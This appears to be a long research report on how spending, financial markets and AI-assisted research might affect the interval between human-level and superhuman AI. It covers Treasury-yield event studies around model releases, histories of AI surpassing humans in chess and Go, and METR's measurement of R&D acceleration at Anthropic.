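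The faster AI spending grows, the sooner it runs out of room to grow further. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If the world economy stayed the same size, reaching 10% would take about ten years at Davidson's rate and a little over four at 70% a year. At the faster rate, spending would be around 8% of world output by 2030. If human-level AI arrived then, investors could hardly increase their spending tenfold again, so the surge would have done more to bring human-level AI forward than to shorten the time from human-level to superhuman AI.

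If analysts are right that spending will level off after 2027, much of that room will remain for a second surge in spending when AI reaches human level.

### What the figures can't settle

Spending on AI and AI capability have both risen since 2023, but this does not show that one caused the other, because any two quantities that grow steadily will be closely correlated. Each may raise the other, and a third factor could raise both. For example, a better algorithm makes models more capable and each chip more valuable, so companies buy more chips even if those chips contribute little to the next model.

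The order of events doesn't settle the question either. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that growth in spending had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch. But companies order years ahead, so a data centre that opens in 2026 may have been ordered in 2023 in anticipation of a model that didn't yet exist.

Researchers could measure how much spending improves AI by studying cases where chips arrived early or late for reasons unrelated to the developer's progress. For example, a fault at a power station might delay one developer's chips by six months, while a similar developer received the same number on time. Any later gap in capability between their models would be evidence of how much the chips contributed. A single comparison would be weak evidence, but developers and cloud companies have records of many delays.

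To measure the opposite effect, that of capability on spending, researchers would need the dates of companies' orders and forecasts of how good each new model would be. If orders rose in the weeks after a model beat expectations and fell after a disappointment, capability would be influencing spending. Companies usually update their spending plans only once a quarter, which is too infrequent to separate the effect of one release from that of another.

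Revenue has a similar problem. It can rise because models improve or because more people start using existing models (You and Bye). Growth from new users slows once most potential customers have signed up, unless each improvement attracts a new group. A developer could separate the two by comparing what its existing customers spent just before and after a new release.

Separating the money loop from the research loop requires data from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If algorithms improved faster while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments stayed the same, the speedup would probably come from AI's help with research rather than from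 larger budgets.

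## What financial markets reveal about investors' reactions

Share and bond prices change every trading day, much more often than companies revise their spending plans. If a new AI model changes investors' expectations, prices should react within days or weeks, long before companies install more chips in response.

### How an event study works

An event study compares how asset prices move around the date of some news with how they move at other times. Prices already reflect what investors expect, so they should change only if the news is a surprise. If investors expect an excellent model and get one, its release may have no effect on prices, even if AI matters enormously to investors.

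Other news can also move prices in the weeks around a model release, so the price change around any one release is weak evidence of how investors reacted to it. Averaging over many releases helps, because unrelated news should push prices up about as often as down. Averaging doesn't work if developers tend to release models when prices are about to move for other reasons.

Share prices are hard to interpret. A share may rise because investors expect higher profits, or because they now value future money more, relative to money today. US government bonds, called Treasuries, pay fixed sums, so their prices mostly reflect how investors value future money.

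A bond's yield is the annual return for someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures. When the price rises, the yield falls. For example, a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs about $30.80 at a yield of 4%, and about $31.70 at 3.9%. So when the yield falls by 0.1 percentage points, investors pay about 3% more for the same $100.

### Yields around 30 model releases

The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines Treasury yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around a release and were still lower about six weeks later.

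Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain this, since outside testers often see models early. METR, for instance, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

More than half of the releases came in 2025, often only days apart. To separate their effects, Andrews and Farboodi treat each day's change in yield as a sum:

change in yield on day t = Σ α(t − τ) + other news

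The sum covers every release date τ within 30 trading days of day t. For example, α(5) is the typical change five days after a release. Adding up the α terms from the start of the window gives the total change around a release.

Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether yields reacted to how good each model was, using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. One Metaculus question asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. This report's definition of human-level AI doesn't require robotic abilities. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which they count as good news about the pace of progress, and later around the time of the other 13.

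They used three tests to check whether chance could explain the results:

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields changed around them.
- **Shifted yields.** They kept the real release dates but moved the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for one company hurrying out a model because a rival has just released one, but it leaves only 22 usable dates.
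- **Matching ranks.** They checked whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward most.

The table gives the probability of seeing changes at least this large if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. Researchers often treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
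|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All usable dates | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 30 | Matching ranks | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is strongest for good news and for the shorter window, so there is stronger support for the fall happening than for it lasting six weeks.

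Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether coincidences could explain their result. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date made little difference. Leaving out certain groups of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. For long-term bonds, the good-news result remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. It also held up when they drew the random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

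The S&P 500 index of large US companies and Nvidia's share price showed no clear reaction to either kind of release.

### Why yields should have risen

Standard theory predicts that good news about AI will raise interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the simplest version of the theory:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and σ measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. People who expect to be much richer save less, as Benzell pointed out, so borrowers must offer them more interest. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

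Expecting human extinction has a similar effect, because nobody needs savings after it. In the formula, this expectation raises ρ. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Share prices could rise or fall, because extinction would make shares worthless and higher interest rates could cancel out the benefit of higher profits.

The link between growth and interest rates also appears in data. Using economists' forecasts from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

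Investment feedback could also raise interest rates. If a better model makes companies want to build more data centres, they will borrow more and compete for the same savings. Falling yields suggest that this effect was small around most releases, or that something else outweighed it.

Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in a standard model, the fall would mean each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. The US economy grows by 2% or 3% a year, so investors would have cut the growth they expected by about half, mostly in response to good news about AI.

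Alternatively, each release could have reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points, but this can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move both prices by the same proportion. Around model releases, the prices of long-term ordinary Treasuries rose more than those of inflation-protected ones.

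### What the level of interest rates shows

The overall level of interest rates also gives evidence about what investors expect. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still within the normal historical range. He concluded that investors weren't confidently expecting 30% growth in the next few decades. He didn't think rates could show whether they expected a smaller acceleration, such as to 5%.

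When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first presented the argument in an online post, they gave two possible explanations for low interest rates. Either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. If the second is true, many investors have yet to react, and a surge of investment could still come around the time AI reaches human level.

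Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, show that low interest rates may also be compatible with optimism. They infer from companies' planned spending that long-run growth will average about 7% a year, with a lot of risk around that average. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because cautious investors accept low returns in exchange for safety.

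### Explanations for falling yields

Uncertainty could also explain why yields fell. Chow and colleagues extend their formula to include it:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose σ is 1 and good news about AI raises expected growth by one percentage point and the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 15 points. The real rate then falls by about 0.1 points. However, when Andrews and Farboodi separated the effect of uncertainty from other effects, uncertainty seemed to explain very little of the fall they observed.

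Yields could also fall if AI's gains went to shareholders while other people worried about their jobs. Those workers would save more, and many would choose safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), uses a different model, in which households compete to own capital before AI arrives and so push rates up. Theory can therefore explain either a rise or a fall in yields.

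A third explanation is that wealthy people save a larger share of their money. If AI makes shareholders richer, they may put some of their gains into safe assets, which lowers yields even if nobody expects to become poorer. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which these savings lower interest rates and so help sustain high share prices and investment in AI. This investment feedback would work through cheaper finance instead of sales.

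Or AI might make government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. According to official US rules of thumb, if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%.

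This explanation requires investors to doubt that Treasuries are perfectly safe. They may well doubt it, since *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) reports that the premium investors pay for the safety of Treasuries has shrunk. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default changed little around releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell after good news, by about as much as Treasury yields. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between the two yields should have widened.

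Several explanations could be partly right. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, an article from the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that cautious saving and better government finances may lower interest rates for some years, even if AI raises growth in the long run.

None of these explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases, but it also rose by 0.5 points around the releases they had classed as bad.

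### Open and closed models

Almost all of these models were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the developer or its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones.

Björkegren found that 30-year Treasury yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower fifteen trading days after a closed release, and 0.11 to 0.15 points higher after an open one. The average change across both types of release was close to zero.

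The models' performance, how far they lagged behind the best available model, and changes in Metaculus forecasts didn't explain the difference between open and closed releases. Whether an open model came from a Chinese developer also mattered little. The rise after open releases was less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some checks it was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Andrews and Farboodi's results changed little when they added Meta and DeepSeek, which develop open models, but Björkegren's list also included Alibaba, Mistral and the open models from Google and OpenAI.

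Björkegren suggests investment as one possible explanation. Closed models come mostly from companies that can pay for data centres with their own cash. Open models let many other companies build AI systems, and these companies may need to borrow. If so, open releases would raise yields by increasing demand for loans, as investment feedback predicts. But he notes that the pattern could have many other causes, including release dates that happened to coincide with other market movements.

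His combined result also fits better with how yields moved over several years. If each of the 30 closed releases had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, yields would have fallen by three percentage points in total. But long-term Treasury yields had reached their highest level in years by September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Either other forces pushed yields up by more than the releases lowered them, or the effects of the releases faded or were smaller than they seemed.

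### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

Share prices are more informative when researchers compare companies with each other, because news that affects the whole market largely cancels out. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. They found that after the release of ChatGPT, companies where it could do more of the work gained value relative to the others.

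*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) applied the approach to R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's leading model, o1, and cost about a thirtieth as much to run.

Zhao identified 733 US companies that had discussed generative AI with investors in 2023 and 2024. By 28 January, their shares had gained about 1.2% relative to those of companies that hadn't discussed it, a gain worth roughly $200 billion. The gains were larger for companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, as one would expect if they valued a cheap model they could run themselves. Over the same days, the shares of AI developers and their hardware suppliers fell 4.6%, adjusted for movements in the wider market.

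Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January, which cut the company's value by about $600 billion. This was a week after the release, so a study of price changes on 20 January only would have missed it. Investors may have needed time to understand the model, or may have paid attention only once it became popular.

The fall suggests that investors expected cheaper AI to reduce spending on Nvidia's chips. Whether it does depends on how much more customers use AI when the price drops. If the price of a task falls by 90%, total spending rises if customers buy more than ten times as many tasks and falls if they buy fewer. Cheaper AI can also increase investment by making new products profitable.

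Chinese investors seem to have expected demand for computing to rise. In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, Li found that 38 Chinese companies supplying chips, servers and other computing infrastructure gained about 29% relative to the market in the 20 trading days after the release, while 99 companies that apply AI in areas such as education and health care lost about 1%. The American and Chinese results are compatible if investors thought DeepSeek would move some demand from American suppliers to Chinese ones.

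Li's evidence is weaker than Zhao's. Li counted each company as a new observation on every trading day, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The average gain of 3.6% over those 20 days for all 152 companies also became a loss of 4.2% when Li compared their shares with a different index.

Spending on AI infrastructure kept accelerating after DeepSeek released R1. If investors sold Nvidia because they expected total spending on chips to fall, they were wrong. But this doesn't prove that cheaper AI raised spending, because companies were already expanding and might have spent just as much without it.

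### From prices to investment

A higher share price lets a company raise money more cheaply by selling new shares, although the rise itself brings the company no money. To raise $10 billion, a company worth $100 billion has to sell buyers a 9.1% stake, but if investors valued it at $200 billion, a 4.8% stake would be enough. Alphabet raised money by selling new shares in June 2026, but that doesn't show that any particular advance in AI made the sale possible.

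Lower yields make borrowing cheaper, though a fall of 0.1 percentage points matters little. Halperin mentioned a recent Meta bond of about $27 billion, on which such a fall would save $27 million a year. Lower yields also make future income worth more today, but mainly when the income is distant. At a yield of about 4%, a fall of 0.1 points adds 3% to the value of a payment due in 30 years but only 0.5% to one due in five. AI chips earn most of their income within a few years, so what customers will pay for computing matters far more to chip buyers than small changes in yields.

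Andrews and Farboodi found that corporate bond yields fell after good news, which is the best evidence that model releases made it cheaper for companies to raise money. None of these studies shows that companies then borrowed more or ordered more chips.

More recently, financing AI has probably become more expensive. MSCI reports that since autumn 2025, many of the largest cloud companies have paid a growing premium over Treasury yields, which have themselves been high. Halperin thinks AI companies' borrowing is probably pushing interest rates up. Companies increased their spending anyway, so cheap borrowing is unlikely to be the main reason for the boom.

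Human-level AI could raise the cost of finance much more. If investors became convinced that it would soon bring growth of 30% a year, the formula that Chow and colleagues start from would imply real interest rates of about 31%. A payment of $100 due in five years is worth about $91 today at a real rate of 2%, but only $26 at 31%. A chip factory that earned nothing for five years would therefore need about 3.5 times as much expected income to attract the same investment. The higher rate would hardly affect chips that a company could start using within a month. Human-level AI might make even a slow project profitable enough, but high interest rates would favour buying or renting existing chips over building new factories.

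## How long AI took to pass through the human range in single tasks

Nobody can yet measure the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, but AI has already surpassed people in several single tasks. For each task, researchers can look for the dates when AI matched an ordinary person or a novice, when it matched the best person, and when it was far better than any person.

The time between the first two dates is how long AI took to cross the human range. Only the time after the second date resembles the interval from human-level to superhuman AI, and it does so loosely. Human-level AI, as defined here, only has to match professionals, so the interval also includes the climb from professional to champion.

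### Chess, Go and other older cases

Chess has the best records because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player who leads by D points should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, or about 91% with a lead of 400. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program at about 800 in 1957, the level of a human beginner. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, while Garry Kasparov, the top-rated player, had 2851. The crossing took 49 years.

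The highest human chess rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. By July 2020, the best program was rated 3558. If programs gained points steadily after 2006, their lead over Carlsen's record passed 400 points around 2014, about eight years after they overtook the best human. This date is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to top human level, which they reached in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Eight months later, Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone head start. Fine Art won 30 of 34 games when giving professionals the same head start, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*.

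AI took three years to cross the human range in recognising objects in photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median error rate of five volunteers, 19%, as the novice level. AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. In 2015, another network reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a trained person. But only two trained people were tested, and 5.1% was the better score. If a more talented person had been tested, AI might have taken years longer to cross the range.

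| Task | Novice level | Top human level | Time to cross | Far ahead | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years | No clear date | – |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years | About 2014 | About 8 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years | January 2018 | Under a year |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 years | Not shown | – |
| Photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | No clear date | – |

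Three of the tasks have no date in the fifth column, for different reasons. In draughts, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no program can reliably beat a player who makes no mistakes. Grace (2020) dates top human level to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw. In image recognition, an error rate of 4.5% leaves little room for improvement.

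In the video game StarCraft, AI may never have passed the best players. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) labels 2018 "superhuman" in a table, but the evidence it gives is that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one strong professional. The comparison also depends on whether the program is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

The second stage is considerably longer if it starts at professional level instead of champion level. The chess machine Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, about 31 years before programs were far ahead of everyone. In Go, AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, a little over two years before Fine Art's win. The two periods differ by a factor of more than ten, and neither is obviously the better guide.

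### Tasks from 2025 and 2026

AI seems to have passed through the human range much faster in recent cases. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Leading models passed the experts about a year later.

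This covers only the top part of the human range. On a selected subset of the questions, educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Models from 2023 were probably already better than an ordinary person.

Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems needed days of computing. In July 2025, a newer system scored 35, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the human time limit. Some student contestants still scored all 42.

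In programming contests, AI went from the level of a middle-ranked entrant to the top in about three and a half years. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its AlphaCode system performed about as well as the middle-ranked entrant in online contests. At the world finals for university teams in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The full range from a novice would have taken longer, because even the middle-ranked entrant is a fairly skilled programmer. Longer programming jobs are harder to place on a human scale. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could manage grew from about 24 minutes of human work in June 2023 to 38 hours in February 2026, but the human times are guesses by language models.

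There is no good measure of how well novices find software flaws. In November 2024, Google reported that an AI agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. By June 2025, a system from the company XBOW led the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report flaws for rewards. Participants who can examine many programs at once have an advantage in these rankings, so XBOW's lead doesn't show that its system could find subtler flaws than the best human researchers.

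The records for research mathematics have a similar gap. In a 2025 contest, teams of experts and exceptional undergraduates, about 40 people in all, solved a combined 35% of a set of problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-grade mathematics. An open problem has no human range to cross, because the best mathematicians have tried it and failed. When AI solves one, it is ahead of everyone on that problem, but the solution doesn't show when AI matched an ordinary mathematician.

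The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* combines many benchmarks to place people and models on one scale of technical and scientific ability, so the result depends less on any single benchmark. The average person scores 0.55 on this scale, a domain expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Models passed the average person in December 2022 and domain experts 29 months later, in May 2025. The expert score is exactly halfway between the other two, so at a steady pace models would take another 29 months to match top performers, and the lab's trend line reaches that level in October 2027. AI would still have to get far beyond that level to be superhuman.

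These dates are based on few human scores. Most groups of people have only two to four data points, and on the hardest questions of one mathematics test, the scale relies on one doctoral student and one three-time Olympiad gold medallist.

### IBM and the price of a first victory

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for the chess computer Deep Blue, described its origins in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). As a student in the 1980s, he read that Belle, an earlier chess computer, gained about 200 rating points for each extra move it looked ahead, which took about six times the speed. Belle was some 800 points below the world champion, so closing the gap would require looking four more moves ahead, at 6^4, or roughly 1,300, times the speed.

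Belle searched about 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue eventually searched 200 million, or 1,250 times as many. Speed alone wasn't enough, so after Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, its team brought in grandmasters to find its weaknesses and added their chess knowledge to the program.

Support for Hsu's chess machines grew as they improved, as the investment argument predicts, though on a small scale. After his first machine won a computer tournament in 1987, his adviser found about $5,000 for the next one. IBM hired Hsu in 1989 and later provided a supercomputer. He recalled having to work a little to get it for the first match with Kasparov, and having little trouble for the second.

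IBM stopped supporting Deep Blue after the computer beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, reports an estimate that IBM had gained $200 million worth of publicity for a prize fund of $1.1 million. IBM refused a rematch, and its spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." Kasparov compared the company to an investor taking profits. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes the company's later supercomputers, including Blue Gene and Watson.

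Hsu tried to continue without IBM. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) reports that Hsu spent a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip, hoping to arrange another match. But Kasparov was no longer interested, and Hsu expected sponsors to be hard to convince. The chip wasn't commercially viable, and he couldn't find the energy to design a new one.

IBM had funded Deep Blue to win a first victory over Kasparov. A second win would have brought less publicity, and a defeat would have undermined the first. Nobody was offering to pay much more for a program that beat him by a wider margin. Customers would have far more use for AI better than the best engineers or doctors, so Deep Blue's retirement isn't strong evidence that investors would stop funding AI once it reached human level. But it does show that the prospect of beating a human champion can attract funding that ends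 once the program has won.

### AlphaGo's successors

The AlphaGo team had worked for about two years before the match with Lee Sedol in 2016, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). When AlphaGo beat Ke Jie the following year, Hassabis and Silver announced in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) that the program had played its last match. They said the team would turn to general algorithms that might help with medicine, energy use and new materials.

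DeepMind dropped Go less abruptly than IBM dropped chess. In October 2017, it revealed a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie faced. It also published its methods and invited other developers to build on them. Tencent already had a strong program. Large companies were still working on Go for most of those eight months, so its short second stage doesn't show how fast a program improves after its backers leave.

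### Chess programs without a rich sponsor

Chess programs improved beyond the level of the human champion mostly without a sponsor like IBM. AI Impacts' ratings imply that programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020. The early ratings are unreliable, but the data show no sign of a surge when programs passed the champion, or of a slump after IBM left.

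Chess programmers got some of this progress for free, because other industries paid for faster chips. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of a decade's gains to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Volunteers did much of the work on those algorithms. Stockfish, a leading chess program that is free to download, gained up to 44 points between its last two major versions, and up to 46 between the two before. The project has a small budget, but supporters donate processor time, and its testing system can use tens of thousands of cores.

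A smaller group of volunteers has adapted another free program, Leela Chess Zero, to play without some of its pieces. In 2025, the adapted program beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast games starting without a knight, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). That November, it played 31 slow games starting without a rook, mostly on one home computer that ran up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players ranging from club strength to international master, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

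Even so, 19 years after programs overtook the best human, the organisers thought that a strong grandmaster with an extra knight would break even in slow games. If "far ahead" means winning at those odds, programs had not yet got there. The date of about 2014 depends on choosing 400 rating points as the standard.

IBM's money may even have lengthened the second stage. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* finds that a program on an ordinary PC had passed human level by 2005. If Deep Blue's 1997 win counts as the crossing, special hardware may have brought it forward by about eight years. There is little reason to think it also brought forward the date when programs were far ahead, since IBM stopped developing Deep Blue. The time between the two dates would then be about 17 years instead of nine. However, Deep Blue won by only one point over six games, so it may not have been stronger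 than Kasparov.

### Why one task is a poor guide to all of them

Lists of tasks in which AI has crossed the human range mostly contain completed crossings, which makes crossings look faster than they are. Suppose AI reached novice level in 100 tasks in 2022. By the end of 2026, a list of completed crossings could include only the tasks that took less than five years. It would omit slow tasks such as housework, for which Margondai and colleagues cite a 12% success rate for robots. AI also doesn't always start at the bottom of the human range. Automated systems were already just below expert level when they first diagnosed diabetic eye disease from photographs, and they still took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

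Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to score. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result within seconds. A company strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people may disagree about why. If superintelligence must far outperform people at such work, AI could take much longer to pass through the human range in its slowest skills than it did in Go.

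The date when AI crosses a given level of human performance on a task also depends on how much the developer spends on computing. The 2024 Olympiad systems took days over problems that students had to solve in hours. Such results show what AI can do regardless of cost, but an employer deciding whether to replace a professional needs to know what it can do for the amount of that person's salary.

General AI also crosses the human range at different times for different skills. The Policy Lab's follow-up, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), separates several kinds of skill. As of August 2026, its main estimate put models above every group of people in scientific knowledge, which depends mostly on recall, but only around the level of a skilled generalist in long practical tasks and abstract puzzles. The trend had models reaching the level of top performers on the puzzles by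 mid-2028, but four of the statistical model's ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by years. By the time AI matches professionals at its weakest skill, it may already be far ahead of everyone at its strongest. The time from human-level to superhuman AI will then depend on how quickly the weakest skills improve.

The biggest difference from human-level AI is that none of the game programs could do the research that improved them. Hsu said his team knew it was building a machine that did a single computation very well, not an intelligent one. Deep Blue could search 200 million positions a second, but people had to design its chips and notice the flaws in how it handled rooks. The eight years in chess and eight months in Go therefore include almost no feedback from AI doing AI research, which human-level AI would have from the first day.

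## Measured research speed and forecasts of the interval

Unlike Deep Blue, today's language models can help to design their successors, by writing code and running experiments for the companies that build them. In 2026, researchers tried to measure how much this speeds up AI development. The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence depends partly on what causes any speed-up. If AI's own research causes it, it could continue on existing chips, but a speed-up caused by spending would need continued funding.

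### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed measurement. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models during the assessment.

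Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

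Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace.

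METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. The missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding either. Even the redacted evidence wasn't conclusive, since METR thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations.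 The published evidence therefore shows that Anthropic has sped up more clearly than it shows why.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, so the speed-up probably didn't begin just before METR finished its review.

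### How much of the speed-up money bought

AI progress has more than one source, so doubling all of it takes more than doubling one. Suppose larger training runs supplied a third of Anthropic's earlier progress and better algorithms supplied the rest. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total:

1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

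Better algorithms, in turn, come from research work and from the computing power used to test ideas. If the two matter equally and only the research work speeds up, researchers have to become about six times (2.5²) as productive. They also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

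In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. That is close to Cotra's guess, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey for several reasons, including this one and the size of the sample.

The required speed-up is much smaller if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had a strong incentive to do so, because researchers who produce more ideas need more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

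software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fixed number of research chips, researchers would have to become 5.3 times as productive for software to improve 2.5 times as fast. If the number of chips grew in proportion to productivity, a 2.5-fold increase in both would be enough.

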